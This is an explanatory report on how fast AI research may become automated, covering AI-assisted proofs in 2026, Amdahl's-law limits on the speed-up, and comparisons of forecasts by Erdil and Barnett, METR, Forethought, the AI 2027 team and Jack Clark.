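AI has meanwhile helped settle major open problems in mathematics. In November 2026, a proof made with AI established the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The model constructed spaces that are continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

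In computer science, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades. Their algorithm finds the links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points of a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without relying on random choices. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed the work in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* and considers such use of AI standard by now. Aaronson wrote in November that another AI-assisted result, on quantum proofs, would have been among the best of 2025, but that he had almost forgotten it days after it appeared.

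Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, and nobody has to build equipment or wait for an experiment. Erdil and Barnett listed proving theorems among the abstract reasoning tasks that seemed easiest to automate, so these results fit their account of which abilities AI gains early.

But only the finished proof is easy to check. A model may work on a famous conjecture for a long time without any sign that it is getting closer, whereas in optimisation every attempt gets a score. The autumn's results are therefore good evidence that AI can find important new ideas, as well as optimise, when the problem is clearly stated.

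AI's results on these problems are weaker evidence about the rest of research. People had picked out the problems long before, so AI didn't have to decide what was worth working on. It also didn't need expensive experiments, which much of AI research depends on.

Successes also get more attention than failed attempts, so it is hard to know how reliable AI is even within mathematics. Some of the advances extended existing methods. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 to raise the record for the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32 (Quanta Magazine, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, 2026).

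### How far each forecast has held

Partial automation has gone further in AI research than in ordinary work. AI led about 26 percent of research and development work at Anthropic by August, while American workers used generative AI for any purpose in about 6 percent of their hours. The measures differ, and Anthropic is unusually eager to use its own product, but different definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

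Erdil and Barnett's prediction about when science would accelerate now looks wrong for some fields, because mathematics, theoretical computer science and Anthropic's own research sped up before AI could handle most ordinary jobs. Their prediction about full automation is still open. AI has not fully automated any research occupation, and most sciences depend on physical work that the autumn's results didn't involve.

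The forecast that AI research will be automated first has done better so far. AI has succeeded in digital work with clear measures of success, as the arguments for that forecast suggest it should. But in August, none of the work at Anthropic had reached the level at which AI needs little or no human involvement. AI could come to do 90 percent of AI research and then stall while ordinary work caught up, in which case Erdil and Barnett would be right about which was fully automated first.

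### The limit set by the remaining human work

A stall at 90 percent would greatly limit the speed-up. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and people have to do 10 of them. If AI does the other 90 hours' work instantly, the project still takes 10 hours, so the gain is at most tenfold, however good AI becomes at its part. Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law:

maximum gain = 1 / share of the work left to people

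Davidson and Houlden's equations imply that a tenfold gain in research labour would only double the pace of software progress. Their simulation starts with a 900-fold gain, which requires that people do no more than about 0.1 percent of the work. Automating the last few tasks therefore has a disproportionately large effect. Going from 90 to 95 percent automation doubles the maximum gain, just as going from zero to 50 percent does.

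The same rule helps explain why widespread use of AI has had so little effect on output. Nordqvist reports time-use estimates that Americans use generative AI in 63 of every 1,000 working hours and save 22 hours by doing so. Without AI, the same work would take 1,022 hours, 937 of them on tasks for which people don't use it. Even if AI did its present tasks instantly, output per hour would be only about 9 percent higher than without AI. AI has to spread to other tasks to raise output much further.

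The share of work left to people can also change without any progress in AI. Part of that work is checking and approving what AI has done, and a company racing its rivals can do less of it.

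## Interviews, surveys and forecasts

No company has yet run its research without people, so nobody can measure how fast AI would improve if one did. Forecasts have to rely on judgement. Researchers and forecasters have given their views in interviews, surveys and published predictions, and several have changed their minds in the past year.

### What AI researchers say in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks and rules the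 researchers had in mind.

Only two of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven researchers mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data, the same two inputs that Erdil and Barnett stress. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

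Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies want to impress investors. Researchers who believe in automated research also tend to leave universities for companies, so the two groups would differ even if working at a company changed nobody's mind.

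Of the 20 people who took a clear position on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. One reason given for secrecy was scarce compute. A former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A startup founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because companies need growing revenue to raise "another $20 billion every year". If the founder is right, a company can't run the software feedback loop for long without the economic one.

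The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, many of whom they found through personal contacts or papers on self-improving AI. They also defined automated research loosely, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building leading models. Today's systems already do that, so agreement that such AI is coming is weak evidence about full automation.

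In interviews with Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Davidson, the five researchers whose estimates Davidson and Houlden used had answered a narrower question: how much faster would AI progress be if AI did all the research? Their direct answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, all below the figure implied by their separate estimates of each source of speed-up, so the result depends heavily on how the interviewer asks. The lowest answer already looks too low, since METR's findings suggest that AI had brought Anthropic close to a twofold speed-up while people still directed most of the research.

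### METR's forecasting pilot

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 people for probabilities in a pilot survey published in August 2025. Eight were experts on AI forecasting, and ten were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, or a millionfold in all, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that in two. The experts' median probability was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Both groups thought that post-training was the part of AI development most likely to speed up sharply, and that a much faster build-up of physical compute was unlikely.

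The participants also estimated how likely a threefold acceleration by 2029 would be if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 percent. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. Most participants would still think the acceleration unlikely, however. The experts considered it likely if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

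The groups disagreed far more about what would happen outside AI. For extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probabilities were all above 18 percent and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration in AI didn't close the gap. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general ability. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. Their view is close to the position that AI research can speed up a lot while the economy lags behind.

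With so few participants, replacing one or two could have changed the medians noticeably. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, although four others had a related master's degree or research experience in machine learning.

The probabilities are also out of date. The faster growth of Epoch AI's capabilities index since April 2024 and the later doubling at Anthropic together amount to nearly four times the earlier pace, on a scale where equal steps correspond to equal percentage gains in effective compute. The comparison is loose because the two findings cover different sets of models, and the faster pace would have to last for two years, but 20 percent now looks low.

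### Erdil's 10 percent and Forethought's 60 percent

In April 2025, Erdil gave about a 10 percent chance to a software explosion in the next decade in which software progress becomes ten times as fast for at least a few months in a row while the stock of compute no more than doubles. Forethought's figure of about 60 percent is the share of Davidson and Houlden's simulation runs that fit three years of AI progress into one. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the simulation starts on the day AI takes over all AI research, whereas Erdil's figure also allows for the possibility that this day doesn't come within ten years.

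To compare them, we can split Erdil's forecast into two parts:

chance within ten years = chance of full automation within ten years × chance of a software explosion after full automation

Erdil gave a 30 percent chance that AI would be able to do all remote work within ten years, and he didn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate. If we also assume a 30 percent chance that AI research is fully automated in that time, his 10 percent chance of an explosion implies a one-in-three chance of one after full automation. If we assume 40 percent, it implies one in four.

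Forethought's figure also needs adjusting, because three years of progress in one year requires software to improve about six times as fast as before, while Erdil asked about a tenfold speed-up. Under the range Davidson and Houlden chose for the initial speed-up, there is about a 42 percent chance that it exceeds tenfold. Multiplying that by Erdil's 30 percent gives 13 percent, only slightly above his own answer.

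Most of the apparent gap between 10 and 60 percent therefore comes from different questions and different dates. Besiroglu's remark that a software-only take-off would be quite likely if human-level AI arrived in 2027 is consistent with this. The calculation is rough, and the dispute about compute for experiments remains. Erdil called his own arguments "not very strong" and thought the chance of an explosion was about even if they were wrong. If an explosion is almost impossible when his arguments are right, his 10 percent estimate implies roughly a one-in-five chance that they are wrong.

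The same differences affect other well-known forecasts:

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Assumes full automation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | Software progress 10 times as fast for a few months, with compute at most doubling | Ten years | No | About 10% |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Three years of AI progress in one year, with chips fixed | First year after full automation | Yes | About 60% |
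| METR's experts, August 2025 | Growth of effective compute 3 times as fast for two years | Before 2029 | No | 20% |
| METR's superforecasters, August 2025 | Same as the experts | Before 2029 | No | 8% |

### Forecasts by the founders of Mechanize

In April 2025, Erdil's median estimate was that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, which he based on the growth of Nvidia's revenue. Besiroglu told Patel that month to take five years or 20 percent off Erdil's estimate, which gives 2040 or 2041.

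In a conversation recorded at Epoch AI in early 2025, Erdil and Barnett estimated when economic growth would exceed 5 percent for several years in a row. Barnett said 10 to 15 years and Erdil said about 35, although they were colleagues who had worked with the same data and agreed that broad automation would drive growth. Barnett's median for growth of 30 percent a year was 20 years or slightly more, and he was 70 to 80 percent sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would be enough to produce it.

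In November 2023, Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job in about 40 years, but by the conversation with Barnett he had already lowered this to about 30, mainly because of revenue. He had expected leading laboratories to take ten years to earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year, and now expected them to do so in 2028 or 2029. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion in October 2026, sooner than even his revised forecast. Revenue is the measure Erdil trusts most, and its growth since the conversation favours still earlier dates.

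Barnett asked whether Erdil should "update all the way", since his revisions kept going in the same direction. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his view often enough to show a bias.

Besiroglu said he would change his mind if a laboratory reached $500 billion in revenue, but not if it reached only $100 billion. If Anthropic's run rate kept growing 25 percent a quarter, it would reach $500 billion in about two years. He would also see it as strong evidence if an AI could finish a new, unfamiliar video game without tutorials, because that would show long-term planning outside software.

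Some of the founders' evidence from 2025 no longer holds. Erdil told Patel that he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that seemed even slightly interesting. By late 2026, AI was supplying the main ideas for important results in mathematics and computer science. This may not have changed his view much, because he and Barnett had argued that mathematics is a tiny part of the economy and that AI lagged mainly in agency and common sense. All these estimates predate the coding agents of 2026, so they may not reflect what the three founders think today.

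FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares repeated forecasts by prominent researchers. Between 2023 and early 2025, most moved their forecasts earlier, though Besiroglu did not. Several moved theirs later during 2025. Everyone in the comparison who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

### Forecasts by the creators of *AI 2027*

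In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI research taking off during 2027, which they considered the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. By December 2025, they had pushed their forecasts back. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo explained that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to 75 percent.

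They then reversed direction. Their main milestone was an "Automated Coder", which they defined as AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

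The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the move in April to faster progress in coding agents. Kokotajlo now thought the length of coding tasks AI could do was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

For August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

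5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, the low end of a METR estimate, the gain would have to grow from 0.04 to 19, and the date would be in 2030. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after a correction, the date would be November 2027. The fuller model behind the medians in the table includes more factors but depends on similar guesses.

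The group made the largest change to its forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company would rather rely on this AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Lifland hadn't expected even automated coding until 2030. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. If both happen, AI would become able to do research and ordinary office work within about a year of each other, although employers might take much longer to use it.

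The main reason for the new dates was METR's report on Anthropic, which implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November. The model's forecast may have been too slow, or METR's estimate may be too high. At the low end of METR's range, the factor would be only about 1.2, and much of the reason for the new dates would disappear.

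Lifland and colleagues checked the result with several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The extrapolations aren't independent, since several rely on data from Anthropic. One is a toy model by Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software explosion happens, but it doesn't show that Davidson now considers an explosion more likely. All the group's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so they aren't forecasts of what governments and companies will allow.

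### Clark's 60 percent

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60 percent chance that AI would be able to do AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, meant a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported this as a model fully training its successor, which is a stronger claim, because a company might have such a system and still keep people in charge. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that Clark gave 30 percent for 2027 and relied mainly on benchmark trends. His forecast does not cover how fast progress would be once AI can do the research.

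Greenblatt's estimate for nearly the same milestone was about half as high. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent, because he had underestimated how long a software task AI could complete when the result was easy to check. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin warns that such evidence is less decisive than it looks, because models still struggle with messy real-world work.

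### What the forecasters stand to gain

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a prediction that its models will soon build their successors may attract investors. But Clark calls his view reluctant, and the prediction could also bring stricter regulation, so it isn't simply advertising. Company forecasts also have a mixed record. Besiroglu told Patel that a senior person, now at Anthropic, advised people in 2017 not to start a PhD because AI would automate everyone's work before they finished.

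The founders of Mechanize have a financial interest in the view that most of AI's value lies in ordinary jobs. It is harder to explain by self-interest why they forecast late dates, because a company that wants to automate all work would find it easier to raise money if success seemed close.

The *AI 2027* team earns no obvious profit from predicting early dates, but its reputation depends on the scenario, and it uses its latest forecast to argue for a pause in AI development. Forethought and METR study the dangers of automated AI research, so their work matters more if such research is near. A programme that trains AI safety researchers funded the interview study. The superforecasters probably had the least at stake in the answer, but they also knew the least about how AI companies work.
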